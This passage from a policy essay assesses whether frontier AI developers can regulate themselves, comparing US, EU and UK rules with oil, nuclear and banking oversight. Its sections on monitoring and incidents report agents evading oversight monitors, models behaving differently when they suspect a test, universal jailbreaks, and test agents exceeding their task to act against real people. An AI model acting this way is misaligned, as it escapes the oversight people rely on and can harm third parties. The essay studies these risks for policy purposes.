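SB 53 combines disclosure with management-based regulation, since a company must have a plan and follow it. It is not enforced self-regulation as Braithwaite described it, because no public authority approves the plan and the legislature has set no minimum standards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them [the companies] to choose what the rules are". New York's law is of the same type, at least until its new office writes rules.

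GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach more favourably. It argues that AI changes so fast that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence for better rules later, by trusting companies to manage their risks while government bodies verify their claims. This is a sensible aim for a first law. But the verification is weak, because the state mostly receives summaries written by the companies, and the law's definition of an incident excludes much of the evidence legislators would need.

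The European regime is management-based regulation with powers of inspection, and it comes closest to enforced self-regulation. The Commission can find a company's precautions inadequate even if the company has fully followed its own framework. But the Commission lacks the power HSE has over North Sea platforms, which cannot operate until HSE has accepted their safety cases.

### The White House accord

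The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

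The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed the following deadlines in December:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

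The accord is voluntary self-regulation. It sets no penalty for missing a deadline and no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the standards are due, so the first audits may have little to measure the companies against.

An auditor could still be useful. One who checked whether Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were running on all its traffic might have found the eleven-month gap much sooner. But the precedents are mixed. Outside certification had no detectable effect on accidents in the American chemical industry, and the independent adviser for the Nimrod aircraft signed off its safety case without reading the reports.

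California is building its own system of auditors more slowly. According to Moses, one law creates state-approved verification bodies, and the criteria for approving them are due in May 2027. A company audited by one of these bodies can cite the audit in its defence if someone later sues it. Another law sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

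### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, has compulsory powers that the accord lacks. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported in early October that the commission's inquiry into AI developers was likely to escalate. Later that month, according to CBS News, the commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios then reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could be costly and might force it to change how it designs its models.

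The commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It is therefore well placed to pursue a company that exaggerated its safeguards, but less able to pursue one that honestly published a weak framework. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It normally gets an order against the company, then seeks fines if the company breaks that order.

### Who else can see inside?

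Outside testers have found out more than regulators have, but mostly at developers' invitation. In 2026, two researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they had deep access and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since announced that it monitors every such training run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

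This is better scrutiny than any of the laws has produced so far, and it led to a change. But METR depends on each company's permission and has no right to go back and check. Anthropic let METR read the most important evidence but redacted it from the published report.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release but relies on companies' cooperation, because no British law obliges them to hand over a model. Even with good access, its tests may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use, because a model may behave better when it identifies a situation as a possible test. The institute reported in December 2026 that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation.

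Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the centre evaluate the capabilities and security of early versions of their models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a wider voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models, but the government kept its terms confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, asked the president to publish them. Until he does, outsiders can't tell what the government looks for or whether a poor result has any consequences.

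### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees may be the only people who notice when a company ignores its framework. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees for reporting a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

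These special protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the protections. Other staff can still use California's general whistleblower law. In the EU, people who report breaches of the AI Act have had legal protection since August 2026.

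On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with them. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

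Without seeing the messages, outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has to be able to protect secrets, and an evaluator's access doesn't entitle staff to tell it everything. But even if the three employees' account is correct, they might struggle to use SB 53. As safety researchers they were probably covered employees, but the Act protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and METR is none of these. California asks developers to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't specifically protect employees who talk to those assessors.

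### Do the developers' proposals amount to capture?

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal rules that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported.

Critics accuse the largest developers of wanting rules that smaller rivals can't afford, as Viscusi suspected of the big textile companies. The largest developers also know the most about the technology, so they can persuade officials that their existing practices are the right standard. According to SB 53's preamble, major developers had published frameworks voluntarily before the legislature required them.

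Supporters of regulation can reply that a rule may benefit both a company and the public. Existing laws in California and New York largely spare small companies, since the duty to write a framework starts at $500 million in revenue. Amodei also proposed making developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would slow the leading company first and give its rivals time to catch up.

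Sacks's charge fails Carpenter and Moss's test when applied to existing law. The state laws impose only light burdens, so there is little sign that they have moved policy away from the public interest. The charge is stronger against a future licensing system, where officials could turn away a newcomer or favour companies they knew well.

Corrosive capture, in which companies get rules weakened, fits the record of enacted laws better. New York cut its fines by 90% and dropped compulsory audits before its law took effect, and California narrowed its whistleblower protections. But Governor Kathy Hochul said she objected to the original New York bill because it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", a reasonable complaint about a law with $30 million fines. Proving capture would require evidence that lobbying by developers, rather than that objection, produced the changes.

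## Does frontier AI meet the conditions for self-regulation to work?

Frontier AI only partly meets the conditions. Its developers are skilled and have some reason to be careful, but nobody has established what good practice is, and the technology may be changing too quickly for anyone to do so soon. There is still a serious case for letting developers choose their own precautions, because detailed rules suit AI even less than they suited the chemical works of 1970.

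### The case for goals over detailed rules

Cary Coglianese, who helped develop the theory of management-based regulation, applied it to AI with the computer scientist Colton Crum in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They start from the point that every regulation generalises. A rule about ladders, for example, works because ladders are alike and fail in a few familiar ways, but AI systems differ in purpose, design, training and data, and companies keep changing them. One database lists over 1,000 AI risks.

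A fixed rule can also fail to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. If a regulator bans developers from using data on race, a model can still learn to discriminate by race using zip codes. The ban may even stop developers from checking for that discrimination.

Coglianese and Crum would instead use management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash that gives a dog room to move while someone holds the other end. Detailed rules could still cover well-understood problems, such as how a chatbot responds to someone who asks how to harm themselves. Their evidence from other fields includes Bennear's pollution study and a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett, which found less food poisoning after food companies had to write safety plans. They concede that good results are "never guaranteed".

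Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *From Principles to Rules* by considering who has the expertise. They think developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators would be better at judging those practices than at writing detailed rules. They therefore recommend that legislators begin with broad principles and make them more specific as knowledge improves.

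Schuett and colleagues base this advice on seven assumptions, including two that are reasons not to trust developers: that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and information. Schuett and colleagues therefore also want close outside oversight and an urgent effort to build up regulators. A government that adopted the principles but put off the oversight would repeat what New Zealand did with its coal mines.

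### Can developers control their own models?

Coglianese and Crum compare regulating AI to using a leash, which works only if the company can control its AI system. They consider the possibility that a system might defy its developer. A system might also behave better when it is being inspected. Oil companies don't have these problems with corroded pipes.

The best evidence that developers are capable is that their safeguards have improved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says this time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, about a 40-fold increase. But the experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, and some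 companies protected their models better than others.

The evidence on monitoring is more worrying. Companies increasingly use AI models as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and use other models to monitor the agents' actions and, often, their written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts to assess how this monitoring might erode.

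Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that by December many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, and they often recognise that a situation may be a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that developers can't yet guarantee that their agents will behave as intended. Many monitoring techniques are also so new that nobody knows their limits well, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

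Frontier AI partly meets the condition that firms be capable. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, but that may not be enough to find the hazards. Occidental could have found the hazards on Piper Alpha with methods available at the time. An AI developer could look as hard as the best oil company and still miss something important, because the methods needed to find it may not exist yet.

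### Can anyone measure the danger?

A threshold in a safety framework is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examined a plan for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June. The plan covers four main dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Khan found no agreed way to evaluate any of them, and no accepted measure for the last two. OpenAI proposed that a government centre develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it would measure.

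Developers can measure how well a model does particular tasks. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Even this is imprecise for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide mainly because METR had too few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR has since added harder tasks, but a time horizon still doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

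Greater access does not always resolve uncertainty. When METR studied the pace of research inside Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about the pace.

The reasonably practicable test is hard to apply to frontier AI. HSE can check an oil company's risk estimates against records of past leaks and fires, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted weapons.

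### How much can change while a rule is being written?

British safety regulations took an average of five years to draft before 1972. In a parliamentary debate on the Robens report, one speaker called it "quite impossible" for drafting and consultation to keep up with innovation (UK Parliament's *Safety and Health at Work*). AI is moving much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, estimate that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. In five years that comes to

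60 ÷ 3.6 = 16.7 doublings,

or about 17, which is roughly 100,000-fold growth. The best public models can now do some tasks that take a person 27 hours. At this rate, in five years they could do tasks that would take one person about 1,400 years of full-time work.

That number is more of a warning about extrapolation than a forecast. There are several reasons to expect slower progress:

- The gains are greatest where a computer can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).
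- Real work is messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Projections from METR's data were 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times higher than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Critics have suggested that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies.
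- Equal multiples may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.
- Developers can't increase their spending this quickly forever. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as one type of training took up a larger share of computing budgets. Tenfold growth a year is the same as doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

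The doubling time seems fairly reliable for the tasks METR uses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The time horizons were much less certain, since a plausible error in the human completion times could make them 2.3 times too high or too low.

The table shows how much time horizons would grow during some of the regulatory delays described earlier. The last column uses METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months.

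| Delay | Growth at 3.6 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks, the target for approving an English high-rise | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months, which approval often exceeded | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 30 months, for the first North Sea safety cases | 320-fold | 20-fold |
| 5 years, for the old British regulations | 100,000-fold | 380-fold |

Even at the slower rate, a detailed rule that took five years to write would describe technology that no longer existed. But slow approval of companies' own frameworks has the same problem. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a regulator that spent 12 weeks reviewing the older model's safety case would have finished after the newer model's release. Approving a general framework instead of each model would only partly solve this, because frameworks can change quickly too. Anthropic revised its automated-research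 threshold twice between February and July 2026.

This assumes that the company carries on while the regulator decides. If the company has to wait for the decision, as the owner of a new oil platform does, a slow regulator delays the product rather than the protection. The public still loses out, because it goes without some of the technology's benefits for a while.

### Is there accepted good practice?

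Frontier developers agree on some basics. They test their models for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and restrict access, and the EU's code of practice has put much of this into a shared document.

But frontier AI does not yet meet this condition. Agreeing that a company should test its models does not settle which test is good enough. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* acknowledged that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially as dangers now appear while companies are still developing a model. AISI hopes to help the industry establish best practice that could later become formal standards.

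### Will developers police one another?

A disaster at one AI company would probably bring stricter regulation for all of them, so each has a stake in the others' safety. Developers have shown small signs of cooperation. Several founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models and published the results. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra also suggests that developers have some motive of their own to be careful.

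The nuclear industry's inspections and grades went much further, but most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they gained nothing from another company's failure. AI companies compete for the same customers. Suppose an accident at one developer led to new rules that cost each rival $10 billion, but also brought each rival $4 billion of business. Each rival would lose $6 billion overall, so it would have a reason to help prevent the accident. If a smaller accident cost each rival only $1 billion but brought in the same $4 billion of business, each would gain $3 billion.

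Developers have a common interest in preventing a catastrophe, but they may profit from a competitor's smaller failures, which are most of what an inspector would find. They also have more to hide than nuclear plant operators did when visiting engineers learned how they ran their pumps. An AI researcher visiting a competitor might learn how to build a better model.

Competition between countries makes self-regulation harder. OpenAI, quoted by Khan, expects AI that speeds up its own development to "increase competitive pressures among developers and nations". An American inspection scheme would have no authority over Chinese companies, and its members could complain that it was slowing them down. Rival countries can cooperate on safety. Western and Soviet nuclear operators founded a world association in 1989, but only after the Chernobyl disaster, and they weren't racing to build a better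 reactor.

Frontier AI partly meets the condition that developers have a motive to act. Reputation gives them a reason to avoid obvious scandals, but competition weakens their reason to take expensive precautions that nobody else is taking.

### Who can challenge the developers?

HSE has both the expertise to judge an offshore safety case and the power to reject it. With AI, the expertise and the power mostly belong to different bodies. AISI has expert staff and works with Britain's cyber and defence specialists, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But it can't demand access to a model and isn't seeking to impose requirements. The European Commission can demand access, but nobody yet knows how well it will use that power.

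Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors visit repeatedly. AI developers still mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although some are now legally required to publish and follow their frameworks.

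Rapid change also increases the danger of regulatory capture because, as Khan points out, a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from whoever knows the technology best. Frontier AI partly meets the condition of having a competent regulator with access, mainly because of the Commission's new powers.

Independent critics are in a similar position. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed parts of its report and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But Anthropic decided what to remove. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may also make other employees more cautious about talking to outsiders.

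Frontier AI also has no obvious equivalent of the offshore safety representative. Oil workers are the first to die if a platform explodes, so they have a strong reason to object to poor maintenance. AI researchers are in no more danger than anyone else, and many own shares in their company. The public would bear most of the harm but has no representative inside the developers. Frontier AI partly meets this condition too, though less securely than the oil industry does.

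### Do small incidents warn of large ones?

Some organisations working on frontier AI clearly meet the conditions. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October it was able to resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Organisations should respond to precursor events in this way, and AISI did so within weeks.

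An agent that breaks out of a test is a useful warning about loss of control because a serious loss of control would probably begin the same way, just as an offshore fire begins with a leak. Minor incidents reveal less about other dangers. Thousands of failed attempts to get weapons advice from a chatbot reveal little about what will happen when a more capable model gives skilled people the one piece of information they lacked, and there may be no smaller incident that would warn of it.

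The count of incidents can also be misleading. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times in one year, 200 the next and 400 the year after, while the share that monitors catch falls from 80 per cent to 40 and then 20:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Share caught | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The incident record looks steady even though the problem has quadrupled. Offshore gas leaks can also go unreported, but AI systems, unlike gas, can get better at avoiding detection. Taylor and colleagues' findings make this a practical concern. Frontier AI therefore partly meets the condition of feedback from precursor events, because developers learn from some incidents but can't rely on the record.

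### How does AI compare with other industries?

The table shows offshore oil and nuclear power after their reforms, and the American investment banks in the years before 2008.

| Condition | Frontier AI | Offshore oil | Nuclear power | Investment banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable firm | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Motive to act | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Accepted good practice | Not met | Met | Met | Partly met |
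| Competent regulator with access | Partly met | Met | Met | Partly met |
| Independent voice | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not met |
| Feedback from precursor events | Partly met | Met | Met | Not met |

Frontier AI looks more like banking than like the other two industries. It is more open than banking was, since outsiders have tested some AI models and criticised the developers' frameworks, while banks kept their risk models private. Banks had more agreement on good practice, through international capital rules, but much of what they agreed on was wrong. A wrong standard can be more dangerous than none, as when Bear Stearns could truthfully report that it met the capital requirements in the week it collapsed.

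The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because oil and nuclear power would have scored much worse before their disasters. AI is still a young industry and could improve a great deal.

### What if the first disaster can't be undone?

The oil and nuclear industries were able to learn from the disasters at Piper Alpha and Three Mile Island. Some people think advanced AI could cause a disaster that leaves no chance to learn from it, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of human control. Others think this is very unlikely. If it is possible, the AI industry can't count on learning from its disasters as the oil and nuclear industries did.

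Fines and lawsuits after the event, the law's usual means of correcting a company, would also come too late. The evidence that a model is safe enough would have to come before the company trained or released it, from tests that are becoming less reliable.

The reasonably practicable test doesn't easily resolve this. Suppose a precaution reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill 100 million people by one in a million. It would prevent 100 expected deaths, worth £200 million at the £2 million per life used earlier. With a disproportion factor of 3, a developer would have to spend up to £600 million on it. If the reduction were actually one in a billion, the limit would be £600,000. Nobody can currently measure the difference between those two probabilities, so two honest engineers could apply the same legal test and reach spending limits that differ by a factor of 1,000.

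## What could be added to make AI developers' frameworks work?

Several proposals would each supply one of the conditions that frontier AI lacks. Some, such as giving evaluators a right of access, need only a law and a budget. Others require proof of safety that nobody yet knows how to produce.

### Safety cases for AI models

When an industry has no accepted good practice, a regulator has little to check a company against, but it can make the company argue that its product is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write such an argument, called a safety case, for their riskiest models, as North Sea operators do for each platform. Unlike a framework, which covers the whole company, a safety case covers one model in one setting. It must also justify the framework. If the framework requires no extra safeguards for a model below some threshold,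 the safety case has to explain why such a model is safe enough.

Their sketch of a safety case has four parts:

- The scope says who can use the model and which safeguards are in place. It also sets a limit on how much the model can improve, through better tools or further training, before the developer has to write a new case.
- The objective says how safe is safe enough. In their example, the yearly chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 people must be below 1 in 10 million.
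- The argument explains why the model meets the objective, for instance because it is too weak to cause such an event even if it tried.
- The evidence includes test results and reports from outside testers.

No developer could demonstrate that objective from experience. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10 million a year, it would need about

3 ÷ (1/10,000,000) = 30 million

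years of operation without such an event. The case therefore depends on the argument, and the argument that a model is too weak stops working as models improve. OpenAI could not rule out the most dangerous level of cyber capability in Astra in August 2026. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably.

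The UK AI Security Institute has researched AI safety cases since 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their frameworks. But in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. In older industries, engineers start the safety case alongside the design and keep revising it until the system is scrapped. In most AI versions, researchers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong.

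Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where a system is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and a clean test flight is only part of the evidence. For an AI model, those decisions might include changing its training to limit what it knows about weapons, or rejecting a design because people can't read its reasoning. A safety case written at the end of development can become "paper safety", a formality that confirms what the company already wanted to do. The Nimrod's safety case went wrong in much the same way.

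The criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who say that developers can use a safety case throughout a model's life, though their main example is release. It is still persuasive, and more so now that models are better at recognising tests. Evidence about how a developer built a model matters more when the model may be behaving well because it has detected signs of a test. The older tradition is also less settled than the critics suggest. They fault AI researchers for recommending "risk cases", a term the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected, but Haddon-Cave had recommended the same term after investigating the Nimrod crash.

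To judge an AI safety case, a regulator would need the developer's training records, staff who could rerun the important tests, and the power to reject the case. The staff wouldn't have to be large. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. If each submitted six cases a year, and each case took ten specialists four weeks, the reviews would take 1,200 specialist-weeks, or about 27 people working 45 weeks a year. HSE's offshore division is more than four times that size. It would be harder to recruit people whom the labs also want to hire, and to finish each review before the next model arrives. Khan points out that a rule requiring approval before release can be enforced only to the extent that the testing agency keeps up.

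Buhl and colleagues suggest starting modestly, by having developers submit safety cases that the regulator has no power to reject. Officials would learn to read them before anything depended on their judgement. The main objection is the risk of regulatory capture, since outsiders could seldom tell whether a regulator had accepted a weak case.

### From broad duties to detailed rules

A safety case is a way to cope when there is no accepted good practice. Schuett and colleagues recommend moving from broad principles to specific rules, which is a way to develop that practice. A law might begin by requiring that frontier AI systems be safe and secure. Once regulators had seen which of the developers' methods worked best, they would turn those methods into rules, such as a requirement to test for a particular danger using a set protocol.

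Some duties can become specific rules sooner than others. Schuett and colleagues consider nine safety practices, including testing, security and monitoring for misuse, and ask how specific each requirement should be and who should specify it.

The Robens Committee's test, that the problem and the remedy should both be precise and stable, can help decide which rules to add. A rule that biological-weapons filters must cover all of a company's traffic, including its contractors', would pass. So would a rule that turning off the filters must not also turn off the logs. A rule about how to test a model for deception would fail, because both the models and the tests change every few months.

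The main danger is that governments will set the duty but never write the rules, as happened with New Zealand's coal mines. Regulators could also write the rules too early. Feakins and colleagues criticise a similar proposal to turn the arguments in safety cases into hard standards, because the argument in a safety case is meant to fit the particular system. Regulators can avoid most of this problem by requiring individual measures, such as the filters, without standardising the overall argument.

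Something like the first step has come up in Washington. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted a broad duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. A duty of care would be the closest American equivalent to the general duty in Britain's 1974 Act. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it could have replaced existing rules with a duty that officials had yet to define.

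### Licensed private overseers

Governments can't easily match AI companies' salaries, so some people want governments to license private organisations to oversee the companies. This is meant to provide competent regulation, which frontier AI only partly has.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes requiring AI companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator. The government would set the outcomes, and private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving them. A regulator that failed to achieve them could lose its licence.

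Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, certify developers that opt in. In return, those developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

The protection gives companies a reason to join, but it weakens one of their reasons to be careful. In the earlier example, the $50 million precaution was worth $20 million to the company. If the protection halved the company's share, the precaution would be worth only $10 million. The certifier would then have to insist on precautions that the company had even less reason to take.

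Private certifiers have a poor record of insisting that standards be met, as New Zealand's leaky buildings and the American chemical industry showed. Hadfield and Clark's proposal that the government threaten to withdraw private regulators' licences would partly address this. But the threat works only if the government can tell which regulators are failing, and disasters are too rare for their number to show this.

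There is good evidence that changing who picks and pays the auditor helps. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a 2013 paper by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with 473 factories. For some of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditing an AI company is harder than measuring smoke, but an auditor could at least check whether the company's filters were running.

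Anthropic (2026) proposed something similar in a policy framework published in June. According to The Decoder, large developers would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system of rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

A competitive market for private assessors may be the wrong model for an industry this small. Khan suggests that with about five labs to assess, a government body could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Because private assessors would have so few customers, the labs would also have a lot of power over them.

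### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his own principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026) sets out in detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

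| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes, and every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes | Yes, including internal training and use |
| Who examines models? | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies | Government or licensed testers, plus evaluators inside companies |
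| Limits on the pace of progress? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All four would strengthen the regulator. The last two would also put someone inside the company who does not answer to its managers, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. Someone would still have to act on what the inspectors find, which the SEC failed to do at Bear Stearns.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The Foundation for American Innovation, which praised the bill, said an earlier version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led that version, has not formally joined the new one.

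The MONITOR Act comes closest to the North Sea system, since a company has to wait for permission. But requiring a licence to release a model would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during testing. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models both before a company uses them internally and before release.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, so victims could recover more of the cost. This would strengthen developers' motive to act, whereas Ball's protection from lawsuits would weaken it. The bill would also introduce civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those penalties matter because a regulator whose only sanction is to block a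 model will seldom dare to use it, as Ayres and Braithwaite warned.

The SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures wouldn't start for 18 months. In that time, the length of task that AI can do would grow 32-fold at METR's newer doubling rate, or about sixfold at its older one.

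### Amodei's speed limit

Most of Amodei's principles resemble the bills. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that developers need to slow down. One of his suggestions is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successors.

The effect depends on how useful the new model is. Suppose that it would make research s times as fast as the old model does, and that the company has to wait w days before using it. If the research would take longer than the wait, the next model arrives later by

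w × (1 − 1/s) days.

A 90-day wait would delay a new model's successor by 45 days if the model doubled the speed of research, and by 81 days if it made research ten times as fast. The wait therefore slows companies most when AI is doing most of the research, which is also when outsiders most need time to catch up. An evaluator inside the company could check compliance from records of how staff used the model.

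Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would delay the successor by only a week in the first example. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. These are real concessions, but Amodei himself argues that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because one careless company is enough to endanger the public.

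Amodei also wants legislation to moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. The SAFE AI Act would let officials require companies to set and keep limits on capability growth. Such limits would be hard to enforce, since METR could narrow its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration only to between 1.3 and 3. But the bill would also allow limits on what goes into a model, and counting computer chips is much easier than measuring capabilities.

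Critics have reason to be wary of Anthropic's role. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Amodei's November principles are considerably tougher than the draft as Hashim describes it, and legislators can take them up without letting Anthropic write the details.

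### The case for relying on disclosure

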